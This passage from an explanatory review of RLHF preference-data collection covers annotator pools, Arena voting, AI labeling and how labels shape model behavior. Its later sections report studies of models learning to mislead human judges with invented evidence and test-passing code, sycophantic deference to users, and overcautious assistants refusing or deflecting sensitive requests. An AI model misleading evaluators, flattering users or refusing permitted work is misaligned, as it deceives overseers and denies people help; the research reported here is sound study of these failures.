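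The experiment reveals less about people's preferences than those numbers suggest, partly because a reward model supplied the labels. For languages other than English, the researchers paired a response that one model wrote directly in the language with a response that another model wrote in English and software then translated. The translated response lost 91% of the time. They chose this pairing to steer the model away from "translationese", the stilted wording that translation leaves behind. The English pairs contained no translations, so the five-language version may have won partly because it had learned to avoid translated-sounding text, which is useful in any language. Dang and colleagues also tested on prompts chosen to exclude references to particular cultures or places. The results are good evidence that general writing quality carries over between languages, but they don't show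 whether an American's idea of a polite refusal suits a reader in Hanoi.

HelpSteer3 offers a test in the opposite direction, with human labels. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the multilingual part and another on the roughly 32,000 English pairs, then tested both on benchmarks in English:

| Test | Trained on English | Trained on other languages |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 79.9% | 82.4% |
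| RM-Bench, worse response longer or more heavily formatted | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| JudgeBench | 73.7% | 69.4% |

The multilingual reward model did better than the English one on RM-Bench with a quarter of the data, mostly because response length affected its accuracy less. When the researchers replaced a short wrong answer with a long wrong one, the English model's accuracy fell by 25 points and the multilingual model's by only 6. That difference may have little to do with language, because a different vendor supplied the multilingual annotators and the responses they saw were shorter. On the benchmark Arena Hard, however, an assistant trained with the multilingual reward model scored 69.8, compared with 87.0 for one trained with the English model. A language model judged those answers, and any bias toward long answers would have favored the assistant trained with the English model.

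Most of this evidence comes from widely spoken languages. About half of the world's population speaks one of the 23 languages that Aya covers. Dang and colleagues say that many languages have virtually no high-quality preference data. When a language has only a few available annotators, it seems sensible to borrow general preferences from several other languages and have the annotators judge what is least likely to transfer, such as etiquette, religion and local law.

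### OpenAssistant's volunteers

Some people will do this work without pay. In 2023 more than 13,500 volunteers built a dataset for an open alternative to ChatGPT, which Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe. The organizers divided the work into short tasks, so that a volunteer who left after five minutes still contributed something:

1. One volunteer writes a prompt, and others check it for spam and quality.
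2. Other volunteers write replies, playing the part of the assistant.
3. More volunteers rate the replies and rank them from best to worst.
4. Someone writes the user's next message, and the conversation branches and grows.

Several people ranked each set of replies, and a voting method called ranked pairs merged their rankings into one. It accepts the most widely supported preferences first and skips any that would create a cycle.

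Volunteers received points and places on leaderboards instead of wages. Writing a reply earned more points than writing a prompt, and a reply earned extra if other volunteers ranked it highly. Moderators had a "Trollboard" listing the people with the most reports and downvotes. Volunteers who copied from ChatGPT were banned, and the organizers searched for phrases such as "as a large language model" to find copied text.

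Volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks and produced messages in 35 languages, but they chose the tasks they liked. They wrote so many prompts that the organizers used a lottery to choose which ones to continue. Of 66,497 conversations, 52,159 consist of a single prompt still waiting in the lottery, and only 10,968 reached full length with moderation complete. English and Spanish dominate, Spanish because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicized the project. A volunteer project depends on the people its publicity attracts and the tasks they choose, whereas a developer paying for the work can ask for more Korean or more replies.

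In a survey of 270 contributors, 89% were male and the median age was 26. About 95% were glad to have taken part, though 41% found the tasks repetitive. The survey went out on the project's Discord server, so it mostly reached people who were still active. A few volunteers did much of the work, which gives their tastes extra weight.

Another problem for RLHF was that volunteers ranked replies written by people, not by the model being trained. Training on the rankings improved the assistants on some benchmarks but not others, and Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the lack of on-policy data was partly responsible.

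### Arena's voters

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, requires less work from its volunteers. A visitor to the website types any question, and two unnamed models answer. The visitor votes for one, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only then sees the models' names. The site combines the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024. That is fewer than three votes each on average, so Arena depends much less on a few enthusiasts than OpenAssistant did. LMArena's *Two Year Celebration* counted more than 3 million votes, and Arena (2026) now reports more than 82 million, along with 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users. Sacra dates those figures to June 2026. At $5 each, 82 million paid comparisons would cost $410 million. But the votes are spread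 over hundreds of models, and the site now ranks image and video generators too, so any one developer can use only a fraction of them.

People use LMArena partly because it gives them free access to leading models, and they may also like the idea of influencing AI. LMArena told visitors that their preferences had already changed how models are trained and which ones get released. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models, but an audience of 10 million a month must be broader.

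In the 2024 data, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. The largest topic accounted for only about 1% of prompts, and subjects ranged from poetry to database queries. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so the votes mostly record first impressions. To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge 160 of the same pairs, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up the facts. Voters agreed with these students 73% to 83% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed the gap mostly to voters missing factual errors. Each pair included GPT-4 Turbo and a clearly weaker model, and people would probably agree less often when comparing two of today's best models.

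Kirk and colleagues applied their own ranking method to Arena's votes and found that OpenAI's models ranked considerably higher there than in PRISM, where several small open models did better. Arena's users asked more about code and practical tasks, while PRISM's participants discussed values and controversies. Which model is most popular therefore depends on who rates the models and what they discuss with them.

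ChatGPT's ordinary users also do unpaid annotation when the app shows them two responses and asks which they prefer. They know what they meant by the question but have no reason to choose carefully. *Users as Annotators* proposes taking the two responses from models of different strength and watching how often each user picks the stronger model:

P(user picks the stronger model) = 0.5 + η(μ − 0.5)

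Here μ is how often attentive people pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (random clicking) to 1. If μ is 0.7, a user with an η of 0.5 picks the stronger model 60% of the time. The method needs many choices per person, because someone clicking at random has a 17% chance of picking the stronger model at least seven times in ten choices. Like other checks based on agreement, it can't distinguish carelessness from unusual taste.

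### The Leaderboard Illusion

The press and buyers follow Arena's ranking, which gives developers a reason to try to rank high. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Arena votes on 243 models and concluded that the site's policies favored a few large companies.

Their first complaint was that some companies could privately test several unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Picking the best score inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions each get a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average.

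The second complaint matters more for training. Companies receive data from the conversations in which their models appear, and Arena showed some models far more often than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena Hard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows how much a model can gain by adapting to Arena's users, but not that it became better for anyone else.

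Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say its experience there prompted the study. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses. They asked Arena to publish every score, limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time, and show and retire models more evenly.

Arena describes these practices differently. Its anniversary post listed more than 300 pre-release tests among the community's achievements, and it has presented anonymous battles and a changing pool of users as ways to reduce bias. In December 2024, after questions from Cohere, it published a policy promising to show models at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues report that they still saw differences afterward. Anonymous voting protects against brand loyalty, but it can't correct for a company picking its score from 27 attempts.

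*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes from this study that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users asking typical questions. Unequal access and selective publication don't show that. The graduate students' fact-checking is better evidence, and it suggests that voters miss errors but usually reach the same verdict as people who check for them.

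Arena is no longer an academic project, but its voters still get free access instead of pay. Its annualized revenue reached $100 million within eight months. According to Sacra, the money comes from customers that pay for evaluations, probably including frontier laboratories.

### Asking the public about a model's rules

Votes on Arena and choices in ChatGPT affect models, but a few projects have asked the public more directly what the rules should be. Anthropic published one, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023, and PRISM's participants each wrote a short set of instructions for an ideal model.

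OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort tied to the Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the US. They had to read English but could write in their own language. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the rules. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. They ranked four responses to each prompt, explained their rankings, and scored and wrote rubrics. Three of the responses represented different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

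OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure supports the Model Spec less than it seems to. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already trained on data about human preferences, so it might have agreed with the participants almost as often without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI could have measured how much the Model Spec contributed by also having the model rank the responses without it.

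OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the assistant to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

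OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or practicality. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondhand summary, names political content as an area where the rules changed. The reviewers also considered risks that no participant could see in a single conversation, such as someone using permissive rules to produce large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI adds that people who judged erotica in isolation weren't weighing it against children's safety.

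Those are fair reasons not to follow a poll automatically, but they leave the public in an advisory role. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence and had no authority. They never saw the final proposals, so OpenAI can't be sure it understood the participants correctly. OpenAI also said in advance that it was less likely to change its highest-level rules. It has since written in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

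How a developer asks people for their preferences also affects what it learns. In PRISM, the qualities people called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they gave an hour later for choosing a particular model's answers. Two companies could therefore get different instructions from the same public if one asks people to write rules and the other asks them to rank responses.

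## How collection choices show up in model behavior

When an assistant flatters its users or turns every answer into a bulleted list, people often blame the annotators. The surest way to check is to retrain with different preference data and keep everything else the same. More often, researchers search existing data for patterns in what annotators chose. Such patterns show what a reward model could learn, but not whether an assistant learned it. Some plausible explanations have neither kind of support.

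### When workers chose the more harmful reply

For the red-teaming part of Anthropic's 2022 project, workers tried to provoke bad behavior, chose the more harmful of two replies and continued the conversation from it. Suppose a worker asks for help planning a bank robbery. One reply refuses and explains why, and the other suggests a quiet time of day. The worker picks the second, so the refusal is left out of the conversation, and the model writes the next two replies with its own helpful answer already in the context.

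In training, the reply the worker passed over counts as the better one, but it may still be poor if the conversation keeps getting worse. Bai and colleagues think this made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. Their data had plenty of examples of what to avoid, but beyond the first turn it had no examples of sophisticated answers to harmful requests. A model could probably get a very good harmlessness score by answering such requests with "I can't answer that", and learning to recognize harmful requests is easier than learning to be useful.

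"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports that many early assistants gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. During reinforcement learning, the assistant's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well inside their range. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

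The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they advised others to have workers choose the better reply. But in early trials, workers who had to provoke harmful replies while picking the least harmful one sometimes got confused and made mistakes.

This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Bai and colleagues had no matching assistant trained on conversations that improved. The mix of prompts may have mattered as much as whether the conversations improved or worsened, since changing the mix helped.

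In a controlled test of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, the researchers trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, raising the share of harmlessness data from zero to 100% in steps of ten points. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, so the two sets of labels often conflicted. Models trained on a mixture could learn both, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. Giving the harmlessness data ten times its normal weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

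Workers found it far easier to provoke harmful responses from assistants trained only for helpfulness. Assistants trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were much less harmful and still very helpful.

When labeling, the workers often preferred answers with dead links, which rewards a model for inventing sources. Even so, RLHF raised the larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, so a bad habit among annotators doesn't necessarily make a model less honest overall.

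### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment that changed only the labels. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, they found that voters on Arena tended to reject refusals, often in favor of a reply with toxic content. They trained a small reward model on Arena's votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. The model scored 8.9%, so it usually preferred an unsafe reply.

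The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected replies in up to 1,000 pairs where one reply most clearly refused and the other complied. With 1,000 pairs swapped, the reward model's safety accuracy rose to 46.2%. Its accuracy in other areas, including mathematics and instruction following, changed by no more than the margin of error.

Because this was a controlled change, the votes were clearly responsible for much of the low safety score. The experiment trained only a reward model, not an assistant, but Movva and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF on Arena data made models less safe.

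Swapping the labels also overrode voters' preferences. An adult who asks for an erotic story may sincerely prefer the reply that doesn't refuse. In effect, the swap replaced labels describing which reply people preferred with labels prescribing which reply the model should give.

The same swap raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112 points in Arena's ranking, moving it past Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, enough to turn an even match into a 57% chance of winning. When the researchers removed every pair in which either reply refused (8.8% of the data), voters' preference for sexual content didn't change, so a dislike of refusals can't fully explain that preference.

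### Wrong answers that convince people

If annotators can't check an answer, they may reward one that only sounds right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs.

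People judged each model's work from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task. The 35 readers, hired through Upwork, had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong work.

| Task | What training rewarded | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A score from a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
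| Reading | A score from a reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often overall, although it was hardly more accurate. The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented evidence that people found more convincing. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the few simple tests people tried.

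The time limits applied only to the people who judged the finished models. The judgments behind the first reward model had no time limit, and the programming reward didn't use human labels. The study therefore doesn't show that hurried labeling makes a model misleading. Its best evidence about the cause comes from an extra experiment that rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

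The reading results are in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that training had cut the passages so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

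Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose, whereas in the original setup it had fallen. The older model or the lack of written reasoning may therefore have contributed to the original result. They reran only the version that used Arena votes and didn't repeat the human judgments.

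Members of the original team replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They pointed out that popular training software often cuts long inputs short. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read a long document.

That is a fair defense of the reward model, since busy annotators may well judge an answer without reading its source. It works less well for the model being trained, because a developer would normally give that model the whole document. The reading results show what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has enough information to find the right answer. The programming results are better evidence about ordinary training. Training also cut about a third of the programming problem descriptions, but the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect.

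### What different datasets reward

The rest of the evidence comes mainly from analysis of what annotators chose. Researchers usually begin with a suspected preference, such as length, and check for it. Movva and colleagues wanted to find preferences they hadn't thought of. Their method has three steps:

1. Software converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's numbers from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then describes the difference using about four of 32 features.
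2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and gives the feature a name, such as "uses emojis".
3. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics. The table shows some of the results for five of the datasets, as percentage-point changes in the chance of winning.

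| Dataset | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 dataset | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question (+7) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14); going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | A neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14); definitive opinions (−8) |
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing a request (−31) |
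| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
| Reddit | Anecdotes and encouragement (+10); slang (+7) | Not listed here |

These are correlations, and the features miss much of what influences people's choices. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features scored 0.67 at predicting those choices, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary reward model. They do seem to capture some of what annotators had in mind. In Community Alignment, 60% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one feature present in the pair, compared with 33% for features that were absent.

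Anthropic's workers favored refusing unethical requests, while Arena's voters penalized refusals more than anything else. Developers often combine public datasets, and a reward model trained on both of these datasets would learn from contradictory labels.

A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson from a correlation. Three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described their politics as center or left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result for sustainability. The examples suggest that the responses brought up the environment when nobody had asked about it. A reward model could still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant, as in an answer about home insulation.

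### Length, formatting and tone

The evidence that annotators make models wordy comes from three separate studies. People favored longer responses in *PRIMEAPE*, and the reward model trained on HelpSteer3's English pairs was much less accurate when wrong answers were long. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained an assistant with a reward model built from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The assistant wrote lengthy answers of lower quality. The three results are consistent, but they come from different people and different data, and none of the studies follows one set of labels from collection to a trained assistant.

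There is strong evidence that formatting affects preference labels. Arena's voters favored headings and lists even between responses of equal length. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 points. But annotators also differed most on this feature, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs. A reward model that scores responses the same way for everyone will favor bullet points, as the majority does. When the researchers adjusted this one preference for each person, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, they predicted the person's other choices slightly better. They didn't train an assistant and measure how often it used bullet points.

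Wen and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues (2023) as finding that people approve flawed responses that sound assertive. Anthropic's data shows a related pattern, since workers marked down responses that expressed uncertainty. Movva and colleagues mention an earlier finding that training on this dataset makes models more overconfident, which would mean the workers' preference carries over to the model.

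Workers had good reason to mark down some of those uncertain answers, because a reply that deflects a question is often less useful. But it becomes a problem if the reward model learns to penalize uncertainty in general. PRISM's participants also marked down definitive opinions, perhaps because many of their conversations were about religion and politics. Annotators may therefore want confident answers about a recipe and cautious ones about abortion, and a model trained on data about only one of those subjects would learn to use the same tone for both.

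### Flattery

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether human preference data favors sycophantic responses. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. They estimated how each feature affected workers' choices with the others held constant. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Workers also tended to prefer more truthful responses.

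Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. As they optimized more strongly for high scores, through selection or training, some kinds of flattery increased and others decreased. They also modified the reward model by adding a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. When they used each version to pick the best of many responses, the original picked less truthful answers than the modified one. This comparison was controlled, but it changed the reward model's instructions, not the labels.

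"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested five finished assistants. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer cut Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the tests had no comparison group and can't show that the feedback caused them to defer to users.

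The weak preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in human labels also varied with the stakes of the user's claim. As the stakes went from low to high, the preference rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Arena's voters but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points among Anthropic's workers. The two datasets differ in many ways besides pay, so pay may not be the reason for the opposite trends.

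A weak preference can still have a large effect, because training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. If every agreeing response gets one score and every correction gets another, the best possible result under the RLHF objective is:

new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × e^(gap / β)

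The gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing response 55% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2, and the model agreed with the false belief 30% of the time before training. With a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4, so the model agrees 76% of the time. With a β of 1, it agrees 34% of the time.

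Real training may stop well short of this result, and real scores vary between responses. Shapira and colleagues show that when the pressure is strong, a few flattering responses with extremely high scores can increase flattery even if corrections score higher on average. A model that almost never agrees with false beliefs initially changes much less. In their experiments, which included deliberately biased data, the gap in reward predicted the direction behavior changed. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing responses to stop flattery from increasing.

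The theory explains how a small bias in labels could produce an obviously flattering assistant, but it doesn't show that this happened to any particular product. The best-known case of flattery in a product, OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025, involved feedback from users.

Flattery also has causes outside human preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from a language model judge, using rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the rubrics that emphasized these values wrongly agreed with users 2.95 points more often. Across 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised wrongful agreement by 6.97 points without any new training. The study came from Meta in October 2026 but analyzed public preference datasets, so it doesn't link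 a fault in one of Meta's assistants to the labels used to train it.

### "Delve" and other stories about annotators

One theory is that chatbots use words such as "delve" so often because developers hired many annotators in countries where these words are more common in formal English, and the models learned the annotators' vocabulary.

Annotators' vocabulary more plausibly reaches a model through example answers and edited responses than through comparisons. Annotators who write or edit responses add their own words to the data, while those who pick A or B can only favor words that a model has already written. The nationalities of a workforce don't settle whether a model's word choices came from its annotators, because they don't show which words those people used or preferred.

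Several other causes would produce the same result. Annotators anywhere may take a formal word as a sign of a careful answer. PRISM's participants, who were disproportionately Western, liked a formal tone. The word may also have been common in the formal writing in the model's pretraining data, or in example answers written by an earlier model. Reinforcement learning can also turn a slight preference for any word into a habit, just as it can with a slight preference for flattery.

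To separate these explanations, a developer could measure how often the word appears in the model's output after each stage of training. If it became common during training on example answers, before RLHF, the people who chose between responses weren't responsible. If it became common during RLHF, the developer could show annotators in several countries pairs of responses that differ only in that word. If the annotators' own English is the cause, the preference for the word should be stronger in countries where people use it most.

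Working conditions could plausibly affect model behavior too. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, annotators who work under the same conditions may share the same bias. For example, if everyone on a shift is tired, they may all favor answers that are easy to skim. They would still agree with one another, so quality checks based on agreement wouldn't catch the problem.

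## What AI labels have replaced and what people still do

Developers now use language models for much of the labeling because models cost far less than people and don't tire. A tired shift of annotators can bias a whole batch of labels in one direction. But a model's own biases affect every label it produces, and a developer who collects no human labels has little chance of noticing them.

### How a model labels a comparison

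The developer gives the model the user's request, both responses and some instructions. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a customer-service example in which the developer describes a good response as courteous, clear and concise, then asks the model which of two replies is better. Some developers use a written constitution to describe good responses. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes a procedure in which the model first writes out its reasoning about the two responses. The researchers add this reasoning to the prompt and use the probabilities the model gives to "1" and "2" as its answer.

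Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.4 for "1" and −1.5 for "2". Converted to probabilities and rescaled to add up to one, they become 75% and 25%. The developer can record a plain win for response 1 or keep 0.75 as the label. With a label of 0.75, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when response 1 scores about 1.1 higher than response 2, the same gap as if 75 of 100 annotators had chosen response 1. But the 0.75 is one model's confidence, which may be far from the share of people who would prefer response 1.

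Lambert estimates that 100,000 comparisons cost at least $100,000 from people and less than $1,000 from a model. At the model's price, a developer can afford to label every pair twice. Like people, models tend to favor a response because of its position, often more strongly than people do, so Tamber and colleagues have their model judge each pair in both orders and average the results.

Asking several models helps only with errors they don't share, so people can still disagree with a unanimous verdict. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) had three models compare corrections of ungrammatical sentences and kept only the unanimous verdicts. Four people then judged 100 of the pairs. Where they reached a consensus, it matched 77.4% of the models' unanimous verdicts and 57.9% of the split ones. Those percentages imply 24 of 31 pairs and 11 of 19, so the difference could be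 chance.

### What developers say they use

Models now write most example answers, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. For preferences, Lambert reports that academic studies find AI labels work about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat". The laboratories could be wrong about its value, or have better human data than academics do.

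Among open projects, the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 relies on AI labels, while NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 uses human comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) cites Tulu 3 as an example of how much public preference data now comes from language models. Lambert says many new teams skip human data altogether because collecting it is expensive and hard to organize.

Closed laboratories disclose much less. Anthropic's July 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 5 says that people still select preferred responses, but not how many. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites recent technical reports, including ones from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that large developers train on rewards from rubrics, language model judges and programs. These companies may still collect human comparisons.

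### Do models label as well as people?

Whether AI labels can replace human ones depends on whose labels they replace and what question the labelers are asked. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts from each. The three researchers, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models labeled the texts using the same written definitions. Recent models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, while crowd workers agreed with the researchers substantially less. The texts that models disagreed about also tended to be the ones people disagreed about, and clearer definitions raised agreement in both groups.

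Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a careful person and a model disagree, nobody should assume the model is wrong. That is reasonable for prescriptive labeling, in which everyone applies a written rule. It is less relevant to descriptive labeling, because people can't be wrong in the same way about which of two poems they like.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, tested a combination of human and AI labels on a very large scale. They gathered 40 million response pairs from more than 40 public sources and wanted to find and correct the bad labels. Their method has four main steps:

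1. A language model describes each pair and drafts a guideline for judging it. For a small set of pairs, annotators correct the guideline and choose the better response. They have to look up facts with a search engine and have a model run any code, but the final decision is theirs.
2. The researchers train a reward model, find the human-verified pairs it gets wrong, and retrieve similar pairs from the unverified data.
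3. Several language models label the retrieved pairs. Their prompt includes up to eight similar pairs with human-verified labels.
4. After eight rounds of this, reward models and language models sort the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help.

The method kept 26 million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70, less than Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more. Some of the researchers labeled pairs without pay, and models had already checked many of the answers, so a developer buying from a vendor shouldn't expect the same price.

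The researchers then relabeled the human-verified set in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar verified pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures show that the full method reproduces this team's labels well, but not that it is more accurate than people. The original annotators had search engines and language models, so people working without AI tools were trying to match labels made with more help. The full method also drew its examples from the same verified collection.

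High agreement can even reflect shared mistakes. Suppose 90% of the original labels are correct. A perfect judge would agree with 90% of them, so a method that agrees with 93% must repeat some of the errors. This could easily happen if the annotators had consulted the same kind of model that later relabeled the pairs. Subjective pairs may have no correct label, and 84% agreement on them shows only that the method has learned how this small group judges. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their detailed guidelines may leave out minority preferences.

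Training results are better evidence, because they show whether the labels are useful. In a test of one round, adding data that language models had filtered on their own raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for data that people had filtered. A separate experiment varied the help that the people received:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
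| Starting data only | 71.0 |
| Plus pairs labeled by people who saw only the conversation and responses | 71.4 |
| Plus pairs labeled by people who also saw the model's description and guideline | 72.1 |
| Plus pairs labeled by people who also had search and AI tools | 74.2 |

Unaided people improved the score by only 0.4 points, which is no more than the three sets of pairs differed beforehand. Most of the benefit came from giving people guidance and a way to check answers. That fits the earlier evidence that annotators miss factual errors when they don't look things up.

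Human guidance made a bigger difference over all eight rounds. The reward model reached 79.0 with it and 74.2 without it. When the researchers also reversed the labels their method flagged as wrong, the scores were 83.0 with guidance and 74.5 without it.

These results may understate what current models can do alone, since Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to run the strongest models of 2025 on all their data. They also tested all the language models they had used, including some of the stronger ones, as a judging panel. The panel scored higher than their best reward model on two benchmarks of correctness (89.6 to 87.2 and 87.8 to 83.4) but lower on a benchmark of Chatbot Arena votes (75.7 to 79.8). Models may therefore need less human help to recognize a correct answer than to predict which answer people will like.

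### Sending some pairs to people

If models label most pairs well, a developer can save human effort for the rest. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues send some pairs to people and the others to a model. It is hard to know which pairs need a person before anyone has labeled them.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for labels that don't fit the overall pattern. A language model labels every pair of responses, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels, then use it to score the same pairs. If the scores strongly favor the response the label prefers, they keep the label. If the scores strongly favor the other response, they reverse the label without human review. People review the remaining pairs, starting with those just below the cutoff for reversal. The researchers then repeat the process with the corrected labels.

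On Anthropic's 2022 dataset and OpenAI's Reddit summaries, this method matched the quality of full human labeling with 6% to 7% of the human work. At $5 per comparison, labeling 7% of 100,000 pairs would cost $35,000 instead of $500,000. Assistants trained on the resulting data did better than assistants trained on all the human labels, perhaps because the method removed some human mistakes.

The method is good at finding isolated errors but could miss a consistent bias. If the language model favors long answers throughout, the reward model learns to favor them too, so it agrees with the biased labels and doesn't send them to people. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the labels that look safest, but that sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs in a set of 100,000. That is enough to catch a badly misunderstood task but not a slight preference for length.

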